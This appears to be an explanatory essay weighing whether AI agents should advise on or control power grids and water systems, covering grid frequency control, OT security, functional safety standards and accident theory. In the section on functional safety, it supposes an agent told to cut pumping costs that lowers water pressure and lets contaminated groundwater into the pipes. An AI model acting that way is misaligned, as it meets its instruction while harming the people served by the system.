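# AI agents in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure: security, reliability and whether the efficiency gains justify the risk

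## How power grids and water systems are controlled, and where AI agents could act

Power grids and water systems depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and generators. Utilities have automated parts of this work for decades. AI agents are a newer kind of software that uses a machine-learning model to choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. Utilities are beginning to use AI to advise grid and waterworks operators, and some engineers want agents to control some of the equipment themselves, since better decisions could save energy and money. Others would keep agents away from the controls altogether, because a wrong command can black out a city or contaminate its water. A third group would introduce agents in stages, with limits.

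Much of this disagreement depends on engineering details, especially how fast a system can go wrong and what could stop a bad command from reaching the equipment.

### What happens when a generator fails

A grid has generators, a transmission network that carries power in bulk, and distribution networks that take it to customers. The *Reliability Primer* (2024) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, describes each North American interconnection as "essentially one large machine", whose generators all turn in step. Customers use electricity the instant generators produce it, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America, shows whether they match. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops.

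Interconnections lose generators daily, according to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a guide from the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grids. When a large generator suddenly shuts down, the rotors of the other generators slow, and their stored energy flows into the grid and delays the fall in frequency before any controller acts. This effect is called inertia, and the Western Interstate Energy Board (2016) classes it as a physical characteristic of rotating machines, not a control action. Solar farms and batteries connect through electronic inverters and may have no such inertia, though they can imitate it with varying success.

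Governors respond next. A governor is a speed controller on a generator, much like cruise control in a car. It measures the local frequency and raises the generator's output when the frequency falls, without outside instruction. NERC gives a typical setting of 5%, which means that a 5% drop in frequency, or 3 Hz, would call for the generator's full output, and a 0.1 Hz drop would call for about a thirtieth of it. Governors stop the fall within about a minute but do not return the frequency to 60 Hz.

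That job belongs to automatic generation control, a program in the control centre that works over roughly one to ten minutes. Each organisation that balances an area of the grid calculates an "area control error" at least every six seconds. Without its small corrections for metering and clock errors, the formula is:

Error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

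B is a negative number, in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 Hz, that approximates the area's own automatic response to a change in frequency. In an invented example, an area with a B of −50 and no planned imports loses a 500 MW generator, and the frequency settles at 59.95 Hz. The area's own response covers 25 MW, so 475 MW flows in from its neighbours. The error is −475 − 25 = −500 MW, equal to the loss. A neighbour that exports only its expected share of help has an error of zero. Only the area that lost the generator therefore has to correct the imbalance, and the program signals that area's generators to raise their output.

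From about ten minutes onwards, people do most of the work. Operators redispatch the grid, ordering generators to new output levels so that the reserves are free again. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, report that people perform most control actions in US control rooms while talking to field crews and other control centres. Automatic generation control is one of the few exceptions.

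The N-1 rule requires a grid to keep working after losing any single major component. After losing a generator, operators have to rearrange the grid until it could survive the next loss. They check this with contingency analysis, software that simulates possible failures. The standards require transmission operators to assess reliability every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues write that in practice operators do it every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to reach a solution.

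If the frequency keeps falling despite these measures, a protective system acts. Protective systems are separate from normal control and force a safe state when a limit is crossed. In the western interconnection, relays begin to disconnect blocks of customers at 59.5 Hz so that the rest of the grid can keep running. Other relays disconnect lines and transformers that carry too much current. This protects the equipment but shifts power to neighbouring lines, which may also overload and disconnect, so a local fault can become a regional blackout.

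This sequence limits where an AI agent could act. Governors respond in milliseconds to seconds, which is too fast to consult a language model in a data centre, although a small learned controller on the machine itself might be quick enough. An agent would fit more naturally into the minutes of redispatch that follow, because operators spend them reading alarms, running simulations and choosing among options.

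### From the river to the tap

A water system changes more slowly than a power grid. *How Water Treatment Works*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes the usual steps. Staff first add chemicals that bind dirt and other small particles together (coagulation), then stir the water gently so that larger clumps form (flocculation). The clumps sink (sedimentation), and the clear water on top passes through filters of materials such as sand, gravel or charcoal. Finally, the plant disinfects the water, often with chlorine, and leaves a low level of disinfectant in it to kill germs in the pipes beyond.

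Those pipes can run to thousands of miles in a large city, according to ATSDR, a US agency concerned with toxic substances. Pumps push treated water into them and up into storage tanks, and the height of the water in a tank maintains the pressure at the tap. Under a common control rule, a pump starts when the water in the tank falls to a lower mark and stops when it reaches an upper one. If a pump fails, the tank can often supply customers for hours while someone finds the fault. A utility operating on its own also needs enough standby pumping capacity to replace its largest working pump. NERC uses this example to explain why power grids hold reserves.

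Storage doesn't protect against every fault, though. Water with the wrong chemical dose may already be flowing to customers before anyone notices, and pressure problems can let contamination into the pipes after safe water has left the plant. Pumps and treatment plants also need electricity, so a widespread blackout can cut off the water supply too.

### The equipment, layer by layer

NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that the basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called a set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. At a waterworks the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs fixed control logic for local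 equipment.

Operators supervise many such loops at once, over a wide area, through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. It collects readings from field sites every few seconds or minutes, shows them on control-room screens, raises alarms and sends new set points back to the sites. Field devices generally have enough built-in logic to keep working without instructions from the control room.

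Protective systems operate alongside this chain. On a grid they are mostly relays. Other protective systems include interlocks, which block dangerous actions such as running a pump against a closed valve. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants often have a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and actuators whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. Engineers used to keep such systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but NIST notes that some modern designs combine the two or let them communicate. Their independence therefore now has to be checked at each plant.

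Engineers commonly map this equipment with the Purdue model, which sorts it into levels from 0, the devices that touch the physical process, up to 5, the company's business network. OT occupies levels 0 to 3, and information technology (IT) levels 4 and 5. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that devices at lower levels have more access to critical processes and fewer defences of their own. Security staff use the model as a guide to cybersecurity, although SANS notes that it was not intended as one. NIST advises firewall rules that stop level 4 devices from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 and 0. An AI agent on the business network would need a route through that boundary to control pumps, and an attacker might use the same route.

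In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, used the model to show where AI fits. The table below condenses the list in their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The list mixes established and potential uses, so it does not show how common each use is.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
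|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supply data for training predictive models, or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Predictive models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, site management systems | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
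| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive machine learning is used at levels 0 to 3, while language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may draw on data exported from lower levels. Nearly everything in the right-hand column predicts, warns or recommends.

### Why the equipment is old and hard to change

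Office IT puts the confidentiality of data first. Operational technology (OT) puts physical safety first, followed by availability, data integrity and then confidentiality. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. A bank can restart a server at night, but a treatment plant or substation may have no time when a restart is harmless, and its owner must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

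This makes software updates slow. Both the vendor and the plant's owner have to test a patch thoroughly before anyone installs it, and the system may need to be validated again afterwards. Office computers last three to five years, but OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 and sometimes more than 20, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Many older devices lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and have no spare computing power to add them. An owner that installs another company's software without the vendor's approval can lose its support contract.

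An AI agent would bring much faster change to these systems. The range of available language models changes within months, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026). A utility that spends weeks validating a patch for one controller would have to decide how much of that testing to repeat each time the model behind its agent changed.

### Four kinds of software

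People call very different programs "AI", and these programs can go wrong in different ways. The oldest kind is fixed automation. An engineer writes a rule, such as the tank levels at which a pump starts and stops, and the PLC follows it the same way every time. The joint guidance counts some of this logic as AI without machine learning, so the claim that utilities have used AI for decades may be true but irrelevant to agents.

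In mathematical optimisation, engineers specify a goal and limits, and a solver finds the best solution within those limits. For a grid, the solver might choose each generator's output to minimise total cost while matching supply to demand and keeping every generator and line within its rating. If the equations describe the grid correctly, the solution will stay within the limits. A good solver also reports when no solution exists.

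A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error in a simulator. It reads measurements and outputs an action, such as a pump speed. It can pick up patterns that no engineer wrote down, but its rule is not in a form people can read, and it may act wrongly in conditions missing from its training. Many machine-learning models in OT only forecast demand or flag faults such as a worn bearing. Because they take no action, they are not agents.

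A language-model agent interprets a text request, breaks it into steps, calls other programs and revises its plan based on the results. The underlying model learned to predict the next word, and Rojas and colleagues stress that nothing in that training enforces the laws of physics or the limits of a power line, so the model can write an impossible generator schedule as fluently as a sound one. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. Rojas and colleagues therefore want the language model to plan and explain while a trusted solver does the arithmetic, with a separate check on each result before an operator sees it. An agent built this way includes optimisation, and its numbers deserve more trust than the language model's own, but the language model still chooses which problem to give the solver.

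### Three degrees of authority

To understand a deployment, one needs to know both what kind of software it uses and how much that software is allowed to do.

In advisory use, the AI recommends and a person decides and acts. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents two such tools from a US national laboratory. One, eGridGPT, combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid to make recommendations to control-room operators. The other sorts through alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour. In Kroposki's example, it reports that frequency is falling and asks the operator to approve or reject a redispatch. The joint guidance usually places language models in business networks, and both tools bring them closer to the equipment. Kroposki also lists automation, "especially in emergency condition", among future control-room functions, so AI may later do more than advise.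 In a water system, an advisory program could forecast the next day's demand and propose a pumping schedule, which an operator would then enter or reject.

Supervisory control means that the AI sets targets and conventional controllers carry them out. An agent might set a target output for each battery on a grid, and the battery's own controller would meet it. In a water system, an agent might set the pressure at a pumping station, and a PLC would adjust the pumps to reach it. Automatic generation control has worked this way for decades without machine learning. The arrangement is attractive because the conventional controller can reject a target outside its permitted range, provided that engineers have set a sensible range.

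Under direct control, the AI's output moves equipment with no person or conventional controller deciding in between. For example, a learned controller might open and close breakers on a distribution line, or set the speed of a chlorine pump from sensor readings. The closest entry in the joint guidance is the small model inside a PLC at level 1, but the guidance describes such models as classifying conditions and does not specify whether their output moves equipment.

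CISA and its partners distinguish more simply between passive systems, which make recommendations, and active systems, which directly influence control. Supervisory and direct control can both count as active, although only supervisory control keeps a conventional controller in the path. A system's Purdue level also does not determine its authority. A language model on the business network that can write pump schedules into SCADA has more power over the water supply than a model inside a PLC that only flags a faulty sensor.

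## The case for giving AI agents a role in control

The US Department of Energy is one of the strongest supporters of AI for power grids. The grid is one of 26 challenges it chose for its Genesis Mission, a national programme that aims to use AI to double American research productivity within a decade. The department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets targets of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. The planned methods include reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind some learned controllers, but the department does not specify how much authority such controllers would have.

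The mission's grid projects so far mostly help people plan. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. According to *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, the model would show what happens when large new customers join the grid. Arizona State University is developing a scenario-planning tool (*ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, ASU News, 2026).

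The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also wants grid operators to adopt AI faster. So do suppliers such as OATI and Amazon Web Services, which sell the software. The strongest case that one can build from these organisations' arguments has six premises:

1. Demand and weather-dependent generation are growing faster than anyone can build grids.
2. Operators face more data and decisions than they can handle, while experienced staff retire.
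3. Software can search more options than people can, and search them faster.
4. Unused capacity and wasted energy cost customers money and cause emissions.
5. Faster diagnosis and restoration would shorten outages, so efficiency and resilience need not conflict.
6. Refusing to adopt AI therefore has its own cost, in outages and higher bills.

The conclusion is that utilities should give AI agents a role in control. Most of these organisations ask only for advisory tools. One could also accept all six premises and reject the conclusion, since much of the evidence concerns forecasts, sensors or faster solvers rather than agents.

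### More demand and less predictable supply

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. That would be only about 3% of world demand, but data centres are large and tend to cluster, and their developers want to connect them within months. New generation joins the grid much more slowly. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports that about 2.6 terawatts of generation and storage is waiting for a connection, nearly double all the capacity installed in the United States, and that the waits last several years.

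Wind and solar power add to the difficulty. A few large power stations produce fairly predictable flows, but when thousands of solar farms, batteries and car chargers join them, the flows shift with the weather and people's habits, and engineers have many more cases to study. This complexity is central to the IEA's argument in *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency accepts that traditional methods "may still work" here, but thinks they would waste much of what the new equipment can do.

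AI can speed up the studies that engineers run before they connect a new plant or customer, but these are done well in advance and need no authority over equipment. The number of devices on the grid is a better argument for giving AI control. An operator can telephone a few dozen power stations but not thousands of batteries, so software has to send the batteries their targets. A conventional optimiser could also do this if engineers can describe the devices well enough in equations.

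### Operators' workload and experience

Kroposki argues that operators most need help in abnormal conditions. He describes their decisions using a model by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which an experienced person recognises a situation as similar to an earlier one, recalls what worked and checks it before acting. This is quick for someone who remembers many cases, but those memories are lost when experienced operators retire. A changing grid also produces events unlike any that operators remember. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, for example, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts (GW), above the 67 GW that counted as an extreme winter peak.

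Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that today's operators often have less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which has a product to sell. The claim is plausible, but Khuhro gives no figures on retirement or staffing, so the size of the experience gap is unknown.

The evidence on workload is better. California's grid operator, CAISO, also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service, and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing a day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours of work. CAISO now uses a group of agents from OATI that check the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night, answer questions about procedures and watch for new problems with critical outages. The agents only advise,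 and the eight-minute figure does not measure how many dangerous combinations of outages they catch or miss.

Agents may also replace a shortage of experienced operators with a shortage of people who can maintain an agent and tell when it is wrong. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to adopting AI.

### Searching more options

The N-1 rule already requires a great deal of calculation, and planning for several failures at once requires far more. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. A large storm can knock out more than three components at once. *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains* (Medeiros Coad, 2026) describes a team of national laboratories that hopes to use AI to analyse such storms faster, so that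 utilities can prepare for them.

Even single failures strain existing software. MISO, which serves 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes. Detailed models are too slow to run for every one, so the industry uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage. An operator may therefore miss a failure that overloads no line but causes voltage to fall too low.

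IBM Research and its partners, including Brookhaven, built a neural network called GENCO to narrow this gap. It calculates the flows on a grid up to 30 times faster than a standard detailed solver, although its errors in balancing power are comparable with the simplified method's. It also finds low-cost generator settings up to 85 times faster, and their cost is within 0.3% of the optimum. The team validated GENCO with a year of SCADA data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network. They recommend that it screen most scenarios, that automatic checks flag the suspect or critical ones, and that a conventional solver work those out in full. They do not offer it as a replacement for the tools used in real-time operations.

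GENCO evaluates options but takes no action, so it is not an agent. An operator who makes every decision personally could use it in the same way. The speed advantage is therefore first a case for fast solvers, and a case for agents only if people cannot use the answers in time.

### Unused capacity and wasted energy

How much power a line can carry depends largely on its temperature. Operators often use a fixed limit, although cold or windy weather cools the line and lets it carry more. Dynamic line rating adjusts the limit to current conditions. The IEA reports that lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their fixed rating for about 90% of the year, and projects that dynamic line rating could free up 115–175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide. This would cost a fraction of the $35–52 billion needed for equivalent new lines.

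Spare capacity can reduce congestion, which occurs when a line reaches its limit and the operator has to turn down cheap generation on one side and turn up more expensive generation on the other. Customers pay the difference, and if the cheap generation was wind or solar, emissions rise too. But the IEA says dynamic line rating "does not necessarily rely on AI". Sensors and weather data can supply the new limit. AI could help decide how to use the extra capacity, though conventional optimisation also does this.

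The IEA's best-known projection is that power plants worldwide could save up to $110 billion a year by 2035 if they widely adopted existing AI applications. The savings come in roughly equal parts from cheaper operation and maintenance, lower fuel use per unit of electricity, and longer plant lives. The operation and maintenance estimate shows how much the projection depends on assumptions. The IEA assumes savings of 5% on fixed costs, which make up 80% of operation and maintenance costs, and 10% on variable costs, which make up the rest. The average saving is therefore 6%, although the headline figure is "up to 10%".

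The financial and environmental benefits can also conflict. The IEA projects that more efficient coal and gas plants would prevent 850 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. But the savings it projects from longer plant lives could come partly from postponing the retirement of 170 GW of coal-fired capacity. Much of the $110 billion comes from maintenance and scheduling, so it is weak evidence of the value of letting an agent control a plant.

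Better forecasts have a more direct environmental benefit. Grid operators sometimes order wind and solar farms to produce less than they could because the grid cannot absorb the power. The IEA estimates that cutting this waste by one percentage point worldwide in 2035 would avoid about 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Forecasting software can help reduce the waste without controlling any equipment.

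### Shorter outages

Someone has to detect a fault, find it, travel to it and repair it. AI can shorten the first two steps by comparing readings from many sensors. The IEA suggests this could shorten outages by 30–50%, with software locating a fault to within a 100-metre section of line. This too is a projection. Supporters also expect AI to help utilities detect cyberattacks.

The same equipment can sometimes improve both efficiency and resilience. A sensor that shows spare capacity on a power line on a cold, windy day can also warn the operator on a hot, still day, when the line's safe limit may be lower than its fixed rating. A fast solver can look for cheaper generator settings and test whether the grid would survive a storm under them. The utility must decide separately whether to keep the extra safety or use it to move more power.

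Rerouting power around a fault requires control, unlike locating it, and grids already do some of this rerouting automatically. An agent would be more useful after a storm that damaged dozens of lines in a pattern that no existing switching plan covered. It could work out a switching sequence for that damage, perhaps while operators were still sorting through alarms.

### The cost of refusing

The IEA surveyed grid operators from 13 countries. Nearly 70% used AI for maintenance and operation planning, and 54% for planning the grid's development, but only 23% used it in real-time operations, mainly to forecast demand and generation and to estimate imbalances. The IEA thinks real-time uses are potentially more valuable, and that operators hesitate to adopt them even where the benefits are clear. The Department of Energy similarly describes utilities as having "a low risk tolerance".

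This criticism rests on a reasonable argument. People blame the utility when new software causes a blackout, but they rarely notice the congestion charge that better software would have avoided or the outage it would have shortened. A cautious utility can therefore leave its customers with higher bills and longer outages for years without having to answer for them. Still, the IEA calls operators' caution "understandable" and acknowledges that AI systems often do not account for physical laws.

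A utility could keep agents away from its controls and still install line sensors, buy better forecasts and use a solver such as GENCO. It would give up only the additional benefit that agents would have brought.

### What an agent adds

Most AI tools in the energy sector so far make forecasts, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. *From Generative to Agentic*, a presentation for Amazon Web Services by Wang (2026), assigns demand forecasting, outage prediction and predictive maintenance to conventional machine learning and optimisation. It gives agents jobs such as dispatching repair crews, trading energy and acting as a "co-operator" in the control room, with a human in the lead.

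These jobs all combine several tasks. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system for doing this. Grid engineers use separate programs for scheduling, reliability checks and contingency planning, and each needs specialist skills. GridMind accepts a request in plain language, runs the relevant programs and explains the combined result. Tested programs, not the language model, produce the numbers. One of its agents uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane, then identifies equipment that could fail and traces how outages might spread. GridMind only advises, and it consistently produced correct results when Argonne's researchers tested it on standard grid models.

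The best argument for agents in particular is their flexibility. Fixed automation works when an engineer has foreseen the event, and an optimiser works when someone has given it the right problem. An agent could formulate the problem as the event unfolds. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has described such an agent. It looks for overloads and voltage problems, finds paths the power could take, and reruns the contingency analysis to test its own recommendation.

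The case for moving AI agents from advice to control rests on speed. If software can produce and test a plan in seconds, an operator's approval may become the slowest part of the response. That is presumably why Kroposki wants more automation in emergencies. *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, also lists "predictive online control" as a possible use of generative AI, although people remain responsible for approving decisions in the laboratory's current agent projects. The IEA gives a more specific example of an AI system that monitors voltage across a distribution network and adjusts the transformers itself.

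These arguments apply less well to water. A waterworks can save money by filling its tanks when electricity is cheap, but a forecast and an optimiser are well suited to that scheduling. The tanks also often give staff hours to respond to a failed pump, so there is less reason to remove human approval.

### What supporters would have to show

Supporters need to compare agents with the best alternative a utility could install, not only with its current practice. If sensors, forecasts and a fast solver would deliver nine-tenths of the savings, supporters should credit the agent with only the remaining tenth.

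The case for giving agents control also requires evidence that it works better than having them advise human operators. If an operator has ten minutes to redispatch the grid and needs one minute to approve an agent's plan, requiring approval adds little delay. Control is more useful where there are too many devices for anyone to approve each command, or where a plan would be out of date by the time someone had read it.

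Evidence is hardest to get for emergencies. Supporters see the greatest need for help there, but emergencies are rare, so a learned controller has few examples to learn from. An agent would have to perform well not only on ordinary days but also in severe and unfamiliar conditions, with missing or false sensor readings. Its benefits would also have to exceed the expected harm from its failures, including any that an attacker caused.

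## The case for keeping AI agents out of control

The case against giving AI agents control starts from a gap in the evidence. Engineers have no accepted way to estimate how often an agent would do something dangerous, so they cannot weigh its savings against its failures. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers should be able to predict, test and explain whatever controls hazardous equipment. They cannot yet do so for AI agents to the standard of functional safety engineering, the discipline that justifies safety equipment.
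2. Every added component and connection is another way for a system to fail or for an attacker to get in.
3. Failures would harm people who never accepted the risk.
4. A utility cannot easily go back once its experienced staff and manual procedures are gone.
5. Simpler methods can supply much of the gain.

Utilities should therefore keep AI agents, especially those built on language models, out of supervisory and direct control, but could still use them for advice.

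### Who holds this view

Few specialists argue that AI agents should be barred from all control of infrastructure. CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies are less strict about control in general, advising owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, which still allows some.

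Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objects to autonomous control more directly. In the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf uses the word "dangerous" to describe slides in which the US Department of Energy foresaw eliminating human intervention in nuclear plants. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute also calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting, but that proposal concerns licensing documents, not the operation of reactors.

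Other critics object specifically to language models. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) cites their error rates as a reason to keep them out of nuclear reactors and aircraft. Automation World's *LLMs Have a Place Within Industrial Automation* calls them unsuitable for control logic but useful for summarising text. The common position is therefore to keep language models out of safety decisions and allow little autonomous control until the evidence improves, rather than to exclude AI entirely.

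### How engineers justify a control system

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a plant could cause harm and decide what has to happen to prevent each one. In an example from IEC (2022), a pressure vessel could rupture, so a valve has to open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

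A risk assessment then determines how dependable that function has to be:

Required risk reduction = frequency of harm without the function ÷ tolerable frequency of harm

Suppose a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that reduced the risk by a factor of 80 would cut this to about one death every 800 years, and could fail no more than once in every 80 times the plant needed it. The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers risk reduction factors of 10 to 100, and the range rises tenfold with each level, reaching 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4.

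For equipment that works continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lets the owner of an ordinary control system claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An owner who claims a lower rate has to treat the system as safety equipment and justify it as such. HSE accepts no claim below one dangerous failure in a billion hours, even for the best safety equipment.

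The owner then needs evidence that the equipment meets its target. Physical parts wear out at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate by observing many of them. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning a design error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that engineers therefore gain confidence in software from how rigorously its developers built and checked it. The developers' methods, which must be more rigorous for higher SILs, include analysing the code, proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and testing it comprehensively.

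### Where a learned model fits badly

These methods assume that the design of a program determines what it does. Khlaaf points out that the design of a learned model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. An inspector could read every line of the training program and still not know how the finished controller would respond to an unusual set of pressure readings. Ladkin (2024) likewise writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software. Ladkin exempts older, rule-based AI, most of which engineers can verify in the usual way.

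Could enough testing fill the gap? If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate, the test time needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target is roughly:

Hours without a dangerous failure = 3 ÷ target failures per hour

Testing for a target of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years. A hundred identical controllers could complete the test in about four months, but they would need more than 3,000 years for a target of one failure in a billion hours. The result would hold only if test conditions matched those in service, including the rare emergencies, and nobody changed the model afterwards. Ladkin notes that engineers still dispute the use of statistical evidence for safety-related software.

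Language-model agents are also harder to put through a hazard analysis. An agent that chooses its own steps and calls other programs can fail in ways that nobody listed, whereas a learned controller that sets the speed of one pump can only get that speed wrong. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, and that the number of possible uses makes their risks "intractable" to evaluate. Agents are therefore hard to certify mainly because of the flexibility that supporters value most in them.

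Making agents follow instructions more reliably would not solve this. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what people intended, because a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. For example, an agent told to cut pumping costs might do so by lowering the water pressure, letting contaminated groundwater seep into the pipes.

The standards are still beginning to allow some AI. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* interprets it as not recommending AI above SIL 1. Voting on a new edition closed in November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* divides AI software into three classes. It covers one outright, covers another only under additional requirements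 from a companion document, and mentions the third only in connection with the hardware that runs it. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, still foresee AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases". Such AI would need extra stages of work that existing standards do not cover, such as preparing training data and monitoring the model for drift.

Even an agent outside the safety function needs a failure rate that engineers can estimate, though the target may be much less strict. Supporters of agents can point out that the standard of proof above applies to safety functions. An agent that sets tank levels or battery outputs would need no SIL if separate equipment could catch its mistakes. But HSE requires designers to consider failures of ordinary controls too, because these failures make the protective system act more often. In the example above, a dangerous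 condition arose every 10 years and the safety function reduced deaths to one in 800 years. If an agent caused that condition once a year, the same safety function would allow a death every 80 years.

### Accidents without a broken part

The second premise, about added components and connections, draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to disaster. Complexity lets parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets a disturbance in one part spread to others before anyone can step in. In a system with both, minor failures can combine into a catastrophe even though each component appears to work as intended, according to the summary of the theory in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Perrow called such accidents "normal" because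 they arise from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

Power grids are tightly coupled, and water systems are less so because they have storage tanks. An agent could make either system more complex and more tightly coupled by linking things that operators now handle separately, such as electricity prices, demand forecasts and pump schedules, and acting on them faster than people do. CISA and its partners list both effects among the risks of AI in operational technology, and warn that tighter coupling could lead to cascading failures.

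Suppose an agent lets a town's water tanks run low while it waits for cheap electricity. A repair crew has closed a water main that afternoon, and firefighters then open several hydrants. The pressure collapses, even though each decision was reasonable and no equipment failed. Testing the agent alone would not have revealed the danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the work of Perrow and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that, for AI in general, safety is a property of the whole system, so the quality of one component cannot establish it.

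Adding AI can also lead people to remove a simpler safeguard. Ladkin describes the experimental Uber car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her, but in the last five seconds before the collision its software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking and relied on its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact.

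Perrow's theory helps identify where accidents could occur but does not predict how often they will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the actual interactions. Leveson's approach is more hopeful, since it directs engineers to find hazardous states and either design them out or ensure the system can recover from them. Grids are already complex, and an agent that noticed a dangerous combination of outages could make an accident less likely. Perrow's theory is a good reason to examine every new connection an agent would bring, but it does not justify a ban by itself.

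CISA and its partners are particularly concerned about the security risk from AI that creates a path from the internet into operational technology (OT). A utility may open such a path unintentionally, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

### Consent, dependence and simpler methods

IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Setting a target failure rate is therefore partly a moral and political decision. Households cannot switch to a different water main if they dislike how their utility operates, so opponents think a utility should need stronger evidence before giving an agent control than a company whose customers can leave. However, customers never chose the risks of the present system either, including outages that an agent might shorten. Their lack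 of consent supports public scrutiny of both systems more clearly than it supports excluding agents.

A utility that adopts an AI agent now may find it hard to return to manual operation. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. If the utility waits, it can still adopt an agent next year, with better evidence. That can justify waiting even when an agent looks slightly better than the alternative. The case for waiting is weaker if the utility regularly uses its manual procedures or would forgo large savings by waiting.

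Official advice also favours simpler methods. CISA and its partners tell owners to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they consider AI, and HSE prefers simple protective measures to complex ones. Neither body measures how much of an agent's benefit the simpler option would provide. The case for simpler methods is convincing for dynamic line rating, but much weaker for restoring power after an unfamiliar pattern of storm damage.

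### People and conventional controls fail too

The human operators whom agents would replace also make mistakes. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred. An agent with a failure rate of one in fifty would do better than the typical operator.

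Conventional control systems also have serious faults. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants, petroleum plants and machinery. The main cause was poor specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. More than 60% of the incidents therefore had their main cause in place before the systems entered service. Engineers missed these faults even though they could inspect the systems in ways they cannot inspect a neural network.

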